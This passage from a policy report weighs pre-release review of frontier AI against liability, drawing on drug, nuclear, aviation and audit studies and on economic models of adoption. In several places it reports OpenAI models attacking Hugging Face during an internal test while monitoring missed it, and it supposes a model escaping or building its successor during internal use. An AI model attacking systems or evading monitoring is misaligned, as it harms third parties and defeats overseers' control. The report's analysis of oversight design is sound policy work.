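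Hashim also finds the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research useful, and better than those in the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had been promoting since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

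### Objections to compulsory review

Developers that accept some regulation still worry about delay, exposure of trade secrets and legal uncertainty. When Google signed the European Code, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that slower approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Joel Kaplan, who holds a similar post at Meta, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Uncertainty can also affect safety, because a company that doesn't know which tests a regulator will accept may wait for guidance before testing, or pay for documents that satisfy lawyers without reducing any danger.

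Kaplan's complaint is more persuasive about the Act than about the Code. The Act uses a few general sentences to tell developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and without the Code they would know even less about what that meant. Meta also kept the right to comply with the Act in another way. Walker's point about delay is harder to answer, because nobody knows how many useful models a slower process would keep from European customers. The debate over drug approvals shows how difficult such losses are to measure.

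Free-market critics in the United States have focused on state laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) says a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the states' rules. Londono calls a patchwork of regulation "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". On this view, the three bills would add a federal layer without removing the state rules.

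If 20 states each required a separate report that cost $500,000 to prepare, a developer would spend $10 million, as much as the basic safety regime in Ramakrishnan's example, and might learn nothing new. The expense would burden small companies most. So far the patchwork of state laws is less confusing than this suggests, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The objection will become stronger if states start to require different tests or set conflicting standards.

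Some senators have considered replacing state AI laws with federal rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September draft would have overridden these laws, but would also have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The groups behind the ARI letter oppose exchanging strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A single strict standard would be cheaper for a company to follow than several, and the company might test more as a result, so the exchange could improve safety if the federal rules were strong enough.

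Federal rules would also have to remain effective as AI changed. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI but would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, argues that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

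## When early review is worth its cost

The table compares the four older industries with the three AI cases.

| Case | Who has the burden of proof | What triggers review | Who pays for harm | What the reviewer can see | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | The company | Plans to test a drug on people, then to sell it | The company, if victims can prove the cause | The company's trial results | Vioxx's danger to the heart became clear only after approval |
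| Nuclear power (US) | The owner | An application to build or run a reactor, then regular inspections | Insurers and a shared pool, up to about $16 billion | Almost everything at the plant | Davis-Besse kept running with a badly corroded reactor |
| Offshore drilling (US, 2010) | No general duty on the company, unlike in Britain | Requests for permits | Mostly BP | What the company put in its requests | Warnings did not lead anyone to stop work |
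| Aircraft (US) | The manufacturer | A new or modified design | Mostly the manufacturer | What the manufacturer and its representatives pass on | The FAA did not know how dangerous MCAS was |
| AI companies' frameworks | The developer, which judges its own evidence | A model nearing a capability threshold | The developer, if someone sues and wins | Nearly everything, but the reviewer is usually the developer | Companies loosened their promises to pause |
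| California and the Hugging Face breach | The state, after the event | A critical safety incident | Undecided, as the state's lawsuit continues | Published frameworks and confidential reports | OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack, and the state found that the law required no report |
| European duties and American pledges | The developer in Europe, nobody in the US | Release in Europe, a calendar date in the US | The developer, with strict liability for defects in Europe | Documents and models on demand in Europe, whatever the auditor's contract allows in the US | Mostly untested, and Europe has postponed its high-risk duties |

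### What the cases have in common

In all seven cases, the company produces most of the evidence about its own product, so reviewers depend on what it looked for and passed on. In each of the older industries, somebody at a company had seen a warning before the worst harm. Putting the burden of proof on the company did not help when the warning came after the review or never reached the reviewer.

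Several failures happened after approval, when the burden of proof had in effect moved to the regulator. The FDA had to negotiate a new label for Vioxx, and the FAA wanted more evidence before it would ground the MAX. Under such a system, a company has the most reason to invest in safety just before approval. Weil (2025) argues in *The case for AI liability* that approval systems in general give companies little incentive to keep improving safety afterwards. This objection is weaker for nuclear plants, because inspectors stay on site and a shutdown is expensive.

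These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they show more about how review fails than about how often it works. Researchers can rarely count the accidents that a licence prevented. Thalidomide is an exception, because other countries sold the drug while the FDA held it back.

The older industries differ in how quickly harm appears, who bears the risk and how much harm a delay does. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so even an uncommon fault soon shows up, whereas a reactor can run for decades without providing much evidence about the risk of a meltdown. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part, but people living near a reactor may have had no choice. Patients may die waiting for a drug, whereas oil left under the seabed can still be extracted a year later. Early review is therefore easiest to justify when harm is rare, large and likely to fall on people who didn't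 agree to the risk, and when delay does little harm.

Some AI risks show up first in minor failures, but others may not. A chatbot that invents legal cases will soon embarrass a lawyer who relies on it, and the developer can then correct it. There may be no such warning before a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will strike at some unknown time, and every sector that keeps using the technology will then suffer continuing damage. Only some sectors will be able to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harm students' education.

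Each year without a disaster makes the danger less likely. A planner who wants the best result for society should therefore introduce the technology gradually, switching each sector once

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that the danger is real, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would occur if it is, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. L is the present value of everything the sector would lose if it could not switch back.

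In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%. Multiplying them gives a 0.5% yearly risk of getting stuck after a disaster. In the most dangerous sector, the damage would be five times the new technology's output, and L is about 336 times the sector's annual output. The expected loss is therefore about 1.7 years of output for each year of use. The gain is zero at first, because the new technology is initially no better than the old one. After 43 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 3% and the expected loss to about 30% of the old technology's annual output. By then the new technology produces about 30% more than the old one, so even this sector should switch.

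If the new technology improves faster, society should take longer to adopt it fully. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, raising the new one's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% extends the time to full adoption from about 40 years to almost 60. This is because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But the formula implies that the safest sector should switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. And if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it faster.

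A company that expects to bear only part of the damage will switch too early. If it bore half the damage in the most dangerous sector, it would switch after about 32 years instead of 43. Companies may also adopt the technology in the wrong order, because a use that is terrible for society can be very profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that companies ignore would solve both problems, but the regulator would need detailed information about every sector. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time and let companies in other sectors decide when to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy is always better than no regulation.

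The dates are only illustrations, since nobody knows the right values to use for AI. The argument for delay also depends on society learning about the danger as time passes, no matter how little it uses the technology.

### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite. In this model, the harm can be discovered only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

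Suppose a technology would bring $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of also causing $3 billion of damage in each. If everyone uses it in the first period, society will know by the second whether it is harmful. The table gives the expected value of adopting it immediately, without discounting the future.

| | If society can withdraw it | If society cannot withdraw it |
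|---|---|---|
| First period | –$0.2 billion | –$0.2 billion |
| Second period, if harmless | +$0.6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| Second period, if harmful | $0 | –$0.8 billion |
| Total | +$0.4 billion | –$0.4 billion |

It is worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe, but only if society can withdraw it. If the chance of harm were 30% instead, the best choice for an irreversible technology would be to start with slightly under 60% of users. That would give society a good chance of discovering the harm while leaving fewer people stuck with it.

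A developer can usually withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published, because other people will have copies. Gans's argument for speed is therefore much stronger for a hosted chatbot than for a downloadable model.

### Testing, limits on release and liability

A regulator could also let a small group try a product before deciding whether everyone may use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares this with liability. In its model, a single developer can release an AI system to everyone immediately or test it on a small group first. The system may harm people who do not use it, and the developer bears little or none of that harm. The developer may also be more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot tell what the developer really believes.

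A full release is good for society only if

value to each user ≥ (N + χ) × e.

N is the number of people, and e is the expected harm to each of them from each additional user. χ is 1 if the developer suffers the same harm as any other person and 0 if it suffers none. Without regulation, the developer weighs the value to users, which it can charge for, against only its own expected harm, χ × e.

Suppose a system is worth $50 to each of a million people. Society believes there is a 40% chance that the total harm per user will be $10 and a 60% chance that it will be $160, for an average of $100. Releasing the system to everyone would cost society an expected $50 million in the first period, while testing it on 10,000 people would cost only $0.5 million. If the test revealed that the harm was $10, a full release in the second period would gain $40 million. Since the chance of that result is 40%,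 the test offers an expected second-period gain of $16 million.

If the developer had to pay for all the harm and agreed with society about the risk, it would choose the test. But if it thinks there is a 90% chance that the harm is only $10, it expects to pay $25 for each user and releases the system to everyone at once.

A tax based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm can produce the right decision about the final release, but it generally leads to the wrong amount of testing. To correct that, the regulator would have to know how optimistic each developer was, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce their tax.

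Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-stage rule gives the best result in their model. The regulator allows immediate release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it limits the number of people in a test, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The limit works whatever the developer believes, and even if the developer could not pay for the harm. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it limited access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

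However, the proof assumes that society's view of the risk is correct and that the regulator shares it. A regulator who was too pessimistic could block useful products, and the model would not count this as a mistake. The model also assumes that harm from a test depends on the number of users. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a limit on users would not have prevented the breach. Finally, a test is useful only if the regulator can act on the results. If nobody could reverse a release, the regulator would have to allow or forbid it on the evidence available at the start.

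### The case for waiting

The best reason to wait is that no test can cover everything people will do with a general-purpose model. For example, long conversations with chatbots can weaken the models' safety training in ways developers did not anticipate, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes AI's risks seriously but said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that the only appropriate way to address them is to "ship product and learn".

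A government that acts too early may also require the wrong tests. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American law that tried to anticipate problems with home taping. Personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. They warn that such rules are hard to change once they exist. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, whom Governor Newsom asked for advice, agree that early choices have lasting effects, but they argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that early risk assessments can help developers build safety into the technology before its design becomes hard to change.

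Delaying a technology also withholds its benefits. Winter and Bullock think that regulation made nuclear power too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power could have prevented. That estimate depends on how much of the expense came from regulation, and regulation was only one of nuclear power's problems. They add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that limits on AI research in democracies may not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continue the research.

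Reactive governance can discourage innovation too. Gans cites a study that found implant patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

Another advantage of liability is that nobody has to agree in advance on how large the risk is. Legislators who write a safety standard must decide how much precaution is worth paying for, even though experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Weil argues that liability avoids this problem because the amount a company pays rises with the harm it actually causes. In a separate model of how companies choose between technologies, Gans also found that liability did better than advance restrictions in many situations.

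Weil is right that a legislature can pass a liability law without settling the debate. But disagreement also makes liability fail in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, because a company bases its safety spending on its own estimate of the risk. If that estimate is too low, the company will learn this only after somebody suffers harm and wins in court. This may be acceptable for chatbot errors, which are common and usually modest, since a few judgments could quickly change the company's view, but it is a poor way to correct a mistake about a catastrophe.

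### When waiting costs too much

Waiting for information is useful only if society can still act on it. If a published model turned out to be good at designing weapons, the developer could not retrieve the copies. In the $1 billion example above, irreversibility alone turned an expected gain of $0.4 billion into an expected loss of $0.4 billion.

Waiting is also less attractive when the harm could exceed the company's assets, because Weil's argument that liability rises with the harm no longer applies beyond what the company can pay.

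Internal deployment also weakens the case for waiting, because the developer gets any information from that use first and outsiders may never get it. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI called its attack on Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident". A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Reviewing a model before internal use also withholds less from the public, since customers do not yet have access, although it may delay release.

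Even governments that decide to wait before regulating need to start preparing. Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules for now but want governments to spend heavily on the capacity to regulate. Hiring scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that started only when the danger was obvious would probably be too late.

### How far the older industries resemble AI

Regulators of older industries have widely accepted measures of safety, such as deaths in a drug trial, doses of radiation or accidents per flight. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. *Certified Safe*, which supports approval for the most advanced AI, also says that approval would need significant groundwork before it could work well. For now, the lack of accepted measures for AI favours reactive governance, because a court can measure the damage from an accident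 even if no test could have predicted it. The advantage is greatest under strict liability, because the court does not have to judge the company's precautions.

AI models also change much faster than medicines or reactors. A drug stays the same after approval, but AI developers often replace a model within months. A ten-month review, the FDA's deadline for an ordinary drug, might end after the developer had built a successor. Lawsuits can take even longer. A court divided the blame for the Macondo blowout more than four years after it happened, and an AI developer would replace its model several times in that period. This speed favours a precautionary system like the one for nuclear plants, in which inspectors stay with the company and check its work continuously.

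AI companies' expertise is usually an argument for liability, which lets the people who know most choose the precautions. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk and courts can enforce the damages. But the Knight Institute essay argues that people outside the companies often have the knowledge needed to reduce harm. For example, an AI engineer may understand how a chatbot works, but a psychiatrist can better judge how it will affect someone in a crisis.

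For ordinary harms, the companies' expertise is still a reason to prefer reactive governance, since outside specialists can give evidence in court. For catastrophic risks, liability is too weak to make companies use their knowledge well, so the case for early review is stronger. But a regulator would need its own experts and access to the company's results. Otherwise it would have to rely on the company's employees, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

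## Design choices that bring review forward

A law that requires early review can still achieve little if the company hires a lenient auditor or the auditor's warning arrives after the release. Experiments in other industries give fairly good evidence about auditors and inspections, but the evidence on personal accountability and compulsory insurance is much thinner.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

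The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting too many problems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent the regulator a report. The regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit and bar an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

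The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them came under a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
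- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked some of those plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Auditors tended to report figures just below it. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges found 59% of plants above the limit, compared with the 7% that auditors reported.

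The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from picking more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the average drop is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces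 it by almost half.

Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because an honest audit was a serious threat only to them. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, auditors can take the higher pay without doing more work. Back-checks give only a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor more business.

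A similar system could fix one of the problems with Anthropic's draft bill. In the earlier example, a developer expected to save $19 million by hiring a lenient evaluator instead of a strict one. Random assignment would remove that choice, and a levy on developers could fund the pool. Back-checks would also give the evaluator a reason to be honest. If an evaluator expected to earn $5 million in future fees and faced a 20% chance of a back-check that would end its career, a false report would cost it $1 million on average.

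The main difficulty is that AI evaluators have no equivalent of a pollution meter, which should give similar readings whoever uses it. Two evaluators may disagree about a model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. There are also few qualified evaluators, and many used to work for the developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when it takes a lot of work to understand the client. That would make sense for AI, but longer assignments also give evaluators more reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

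### Does inspection change behaviour?

Inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so the effect of inspections is hard to measure. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency had assigned at random in dangerous industries. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones.

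Levine (2012) told Congress in testimony about the study that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers counted insurance claims because employers' own injury records can be misleading. Inspectors often make a company keep fuller records, so its injuries can appear to rise after a visit. Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem, since a developer that improves its monitoring will find more incidents.

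The study found no sign that inspections hurt businesses. About 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment and payroll did not fall, but the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out an 8% drop.

Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. If that is right, many employers had been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves. Inspections may therefore work partly by making managers notice hazards they already had a financial reason to fix, as well as by threatening fines. BP's managers could similarly have noticed that a $1 million test was worth running.

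The US Department of Labor's review of the study rated the evidence as moderate. The inspection agency had picked workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list it picked from, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) supports the result. In a federal programme that had allocated some inspections at random, inspected workplaces had 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. The federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

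The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) points out that agencies can inspect only a tiny share of the sites they oversee, which is why better targeting matters. This is less of a problem for frontier AI, since inspectors could visit every major developer. But AI catastrophes are too rare to count before and after an inspection, as researchers can with workplace injuries. The two studies are therefore good evidence that inspections would reduce frequent failures, such as AI agents deleting customers' files, but much weaker evidence about whether inspections would prevent a disaster.

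### An executive who answers personally

Boeing's chief project engineer approved a more powerful MCAS without knowing about its worst flaws, and at BP the people who made the most dangerous decisions did not set company policy. Britain tried to prevent this kind of gap in banking with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. After the financial crisis, regulators had struggled to show which executives were to blame for their banks' failures. Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in an area the manager is responsible for, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The original law made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators in May 2016.

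In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, a decision that closely resembles launching an AI model. The system was not ready, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that TSB's main supplier was ready for the move. The bank had to pay £48.65 million.

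The case shows that regulators can trace a bad launch to one person, but the fine came five years later and was small for a senior banker. Regulators have fined few people under the regime. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm reviewed it in 2020, the great majority of firms surveyed said it had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence that the regime makes banks safer, because the firms were judging themselves and there was no comparison group.

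Personal penalties are likely to work better if they don't depend on a disaster. Suppose an executive would get a $2 million bonus for launching a model on time, and a ban from the industry would cost them $30 million in future pay. If they can be banned only after an accident, and the chance of one is 1%, the expected cost of ignoring a safety warning is $300,000, so they take the bonus. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering the ignored warning even without an accident, the expected cost is $3 million, and the executive has a reason to delay the launch.

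A company could undermine the rule by paying the executive's fines or insuring against them, both of which Britain's financial rules forbid. It could also give the job to someone with a senior title but no power to stop a launch. An executive who has to prove they took reasonable steps may concentrate on collecting paperwork.

Ramakrishnan suggests a harsher rule for AI. If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not hired competent, independent experts to look for that kind of risk, its officers and directors would be personally liable for the harm. The rule would give directors a reason to hire such experts, because this would protect them fairly cheaply. It would do little to compensate victims, because no executive could pay for $200 billion of damage.

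### Penalties for not looking, and protection for reporting

Because liability can discourage a company from looking for danger, Ramakrishnan also proposes penalties for failing to look. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent investigators. A developer would also face a penalty after a catastrophe if it had left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

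These penalties would have to be enormous to change some decisions. In the earlier example based on Wagner's work, a company expected to save $2.5 million by not testing its product. It would owe extra damages only if the product was dangerous and victims could prove it. The chance of both was one in 200, so the damages would have to exceed $500 million to make testing worthwhile. A fine for skipping the test could be much smaller, because nobody would have to prove that the product hurt anyone. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing the missing test, any fine above $5 million would be enough.

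Ramakrishnan's extra damages are most useful for harms that victims can easily trace. The penalty for omitting a precaution that a rival uses could spread a good safeguard quickly, but it would have no effect on a safeguard that no developer used. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes to liability could fully overcome the incentive not to investigate, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate, with independent parties checking their work before anyone is harmed.

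A company that has found a problem needs a reason to report it. Suppose the fine for an incident is $10 million, and there is a 30% chance that the authorities will find out if the company says nothing. Silence then costs $3 million on average, so the company will report the incident only if reporting costs less than that. A legislature could reduce the fine for companies that come forward. The reduction might have to be large, because the report could also help victims sue. But if the legislature removed the fine completely, companies would have less reason to prevent incidents.

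Protecting employees who speak up makes it more expensive for a company to hide an incident. If protection raised the chance of discovery from 30% to 60%, hiding the incident would cost $6 million on average. The protection has to cover retaliation by the most senior people. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. AI researchers may also hold company shares worth more than several years' pay, so a law that protected only their jobs would still leave them with a lot to lose.

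### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a developer take account of losses larger than its own assets, because an insurer would charge more to cover a riskier model. The table uses Ramakrishnan's developer again, which has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of damage. The figures assume that the law requires $10 billion of cover, that the insurer can see which safety regime the developer uses, and that the premium equals the insurer's expected loss. As before, the developer is strictly liable and certain to be sued.

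| Safety regime | Cost | Premium | Expected loss of the developer's own assets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200m | $100m | $300m |
| Basic | $10m | $100m | $50m | $160m |
| Advanced | $50m | $50m | $25m | $125m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | $10m | $5m | $215m |

The developer now chooses the advanced regime instead of the basic one. Cover of just over $3 billion would be enough to cause this change, but making the comprehensive regime the cheapest would take more than $32.5 billion. If the insurer could not tell the regimes apart, it would charge the same premium for all three, and the developer would go back to the basic one. If the insurer covered the whole $200 billion without checking which regime was in place, the developer would have no financial reason to spend anything on safety.

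*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the conditions under which insurers reduce harm. Insurance makes carelessness cheaper for the insured company, so the insurer has to do enough to outweigh this effect. It can leave the company to pay part of each loss, adjust premiums to the risk, monitor the company, insist on precautions or fund safety research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the insured company's customers, since customers already press companies to fix ordinary defects.

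Trout recommends requiring only a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual like the one American nuclear plants own. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because its losses would fall on the developer. A captive would therefore add no outside money or independent judgement.

Supporters of AI insurance often point to insurance against cyberattacks. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that cyber insurance has encouraged companies to improve their security, because insurers charge companies with weak defences more or refuse to cover them. This explains the incentive reasonably well, but it does not show that insured companies suffer fewer attacks. Their example from commercial property is more convincing. When premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters, owners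 installed new roofs and made other improvements. Insurers can inspect a roof much more easily than they can tell whether a large company's network is secure.

Insurance does not escape the problem that evidence of danger can be used against whoever holds it. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that after a cyberattack, lawyers often restricted what investigators wrote down or recommended, in case the victims used it in court. This makes it hard for insurers to learn which defences work. Trout also notes cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

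AI may be even harder to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes people from several insurers, reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that were not priced for it. Some insurers have started to exclude it. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

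Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI systems directly instead of waiting for claims data. Insurers normally set premiums using past claims, but the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so old claims soon stop being a good guide. Three companies also supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers cooperate, they could offer policies covering billions of dollars by 2030, but that the worst risks would need other arrangements, such as a mutual for developers and government support.

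If developers could buy such policies, they could be large enough to move the developer in the table to the advanced regime, but would still leave most of a $200 billion catastrophe uninsured. The insurer would also have to know which regime the developer was actually using, so under compulsory insurance, insurers would need the same access and expertise as a regulator.

### When review happens, and what the reviewer can do

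A release is a convenient time for a review because everyone can see when it happens, but it is also when delay hurts the developer most. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and other evaluators that regular reports save time and remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. The FDA's experience supports this, since drugs it approved close to a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

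Regular reviews can also cover models that the public never sees. Suppose a developer finishes training a model and starts using it internally on 1 February, then releases it on 1 June. A review at release comes after four months of internal use, during which the model could have escaped or helped to build its successor. A quarterly review at the end of March comes two months earlier.

If reviews follow a fixed calendar, a developer could start using a dangerous new model the day after a review. To prevent this, a law could require quarterly reviews and an extra one before the first internal use of any model much more capable than its predecessor. The trigger for the extra review should be something an outsider can check, such as the computing power used in training or the score on an agreed test, so that the developer can't pass off a large advance as a small one.

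A reviewer that finds a danger may have the power to delay the model, or the developer may only have to publish the result. Publication is cheaper than delay and harder for officials to abuse. It works if customers, investors or employees care enough about the danger to punish the company, but they have less reason to do so when the people at risk are strangers. In the Gujarat experiment, more honest audits reduced pollution only at the plants that had reason to fear being shut down, which suggests that accurate information is not enough by itself.

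A power to delay can also make review too cautious. Officials who expect more blame for a disaster than for a lost benefit may hold back safe models, as the FDA has sometimes held back useful drugs. A time limit would reduce this danger, but if the model could go on sale as soon as the limit expired, the developer might just wait for that date. A better arrangement would let the reviewer impose a short delay immediately but require a judge's approval to extend it.

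### A worrying result a week before launch

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets is a week from launching a new model when a test suggests that the model could help attackers shut down power grids. Its staff think that launching on time carries a 1% risk of a disaster costing $100 billion. They could find and fix the problem by delaying the launch three weeks. The model would earn $10 million a day, so the delay would cost $210 million, but it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

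Under liability alone, the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Suppose victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court if the staff wrote nothing more about the test, and a 90% chance if they documented it properly. The expected liability is then $25 million without the documentation and $45 million with it. A developer that cared only about money would launch on time and tell its staff to stop writing about the test.

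Suppose the law makes the developer publish its test results at launch, but lets it launch whatever they show. An honest account would cost the developer $80 million in lost sales and give victims evidence to use against it, for a total cost of $125 million. Calling the result inconclusive would cost only about $25 million, even with a 10% chance of a $1 million fine for misleading the public, so the developer does that and launches on time. A fine of more than $1 billion would make the honest account cheaper, but the developer would still launch, because $125 million is less than the cost of waiting. It would wait only if an honest account would cost it more than $165 million in sales.

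Finally, suppose an independent evaluator works inside the company and has a 90% chance of seeing the result before the launch. If the developer reports the result, the evaluator delays the launch for the three weeks needed to fix the problem. If the evaluator discovers that the developer hid the result, the evaluator delays the launch for 60 days.

| What the developer does | Liability alone | Duty to publish | Review with power to delay |
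|---|---|---|---|
| Launches on time and says as little as possible | $25m | $25m | $540m |
| Launches on time and is open about the result | $45m | $125m | Not allowed |
| Waits three weeks and fixes the problem | $210m | $210m | $210m |

When the evaluator is present, hiding the result is the developer's most expensive choice, so it reports the result and waits. It would do the same if the evaluator had only a one-in-three chance of finding it. The evaluator could still make a mistake. If the true risk of disaster were below 0.21%, the delay would cost more than the harm it prevented.

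The decision would have been much easier if the developer had run the test two months earlier. Its staff could have fixed the problem while others prepared the launch, and the model would have gone on sale on time. If the fix had cost $5 million, even the $25 million that the developer expected to pay under liability alone would have been enough reason to make it.
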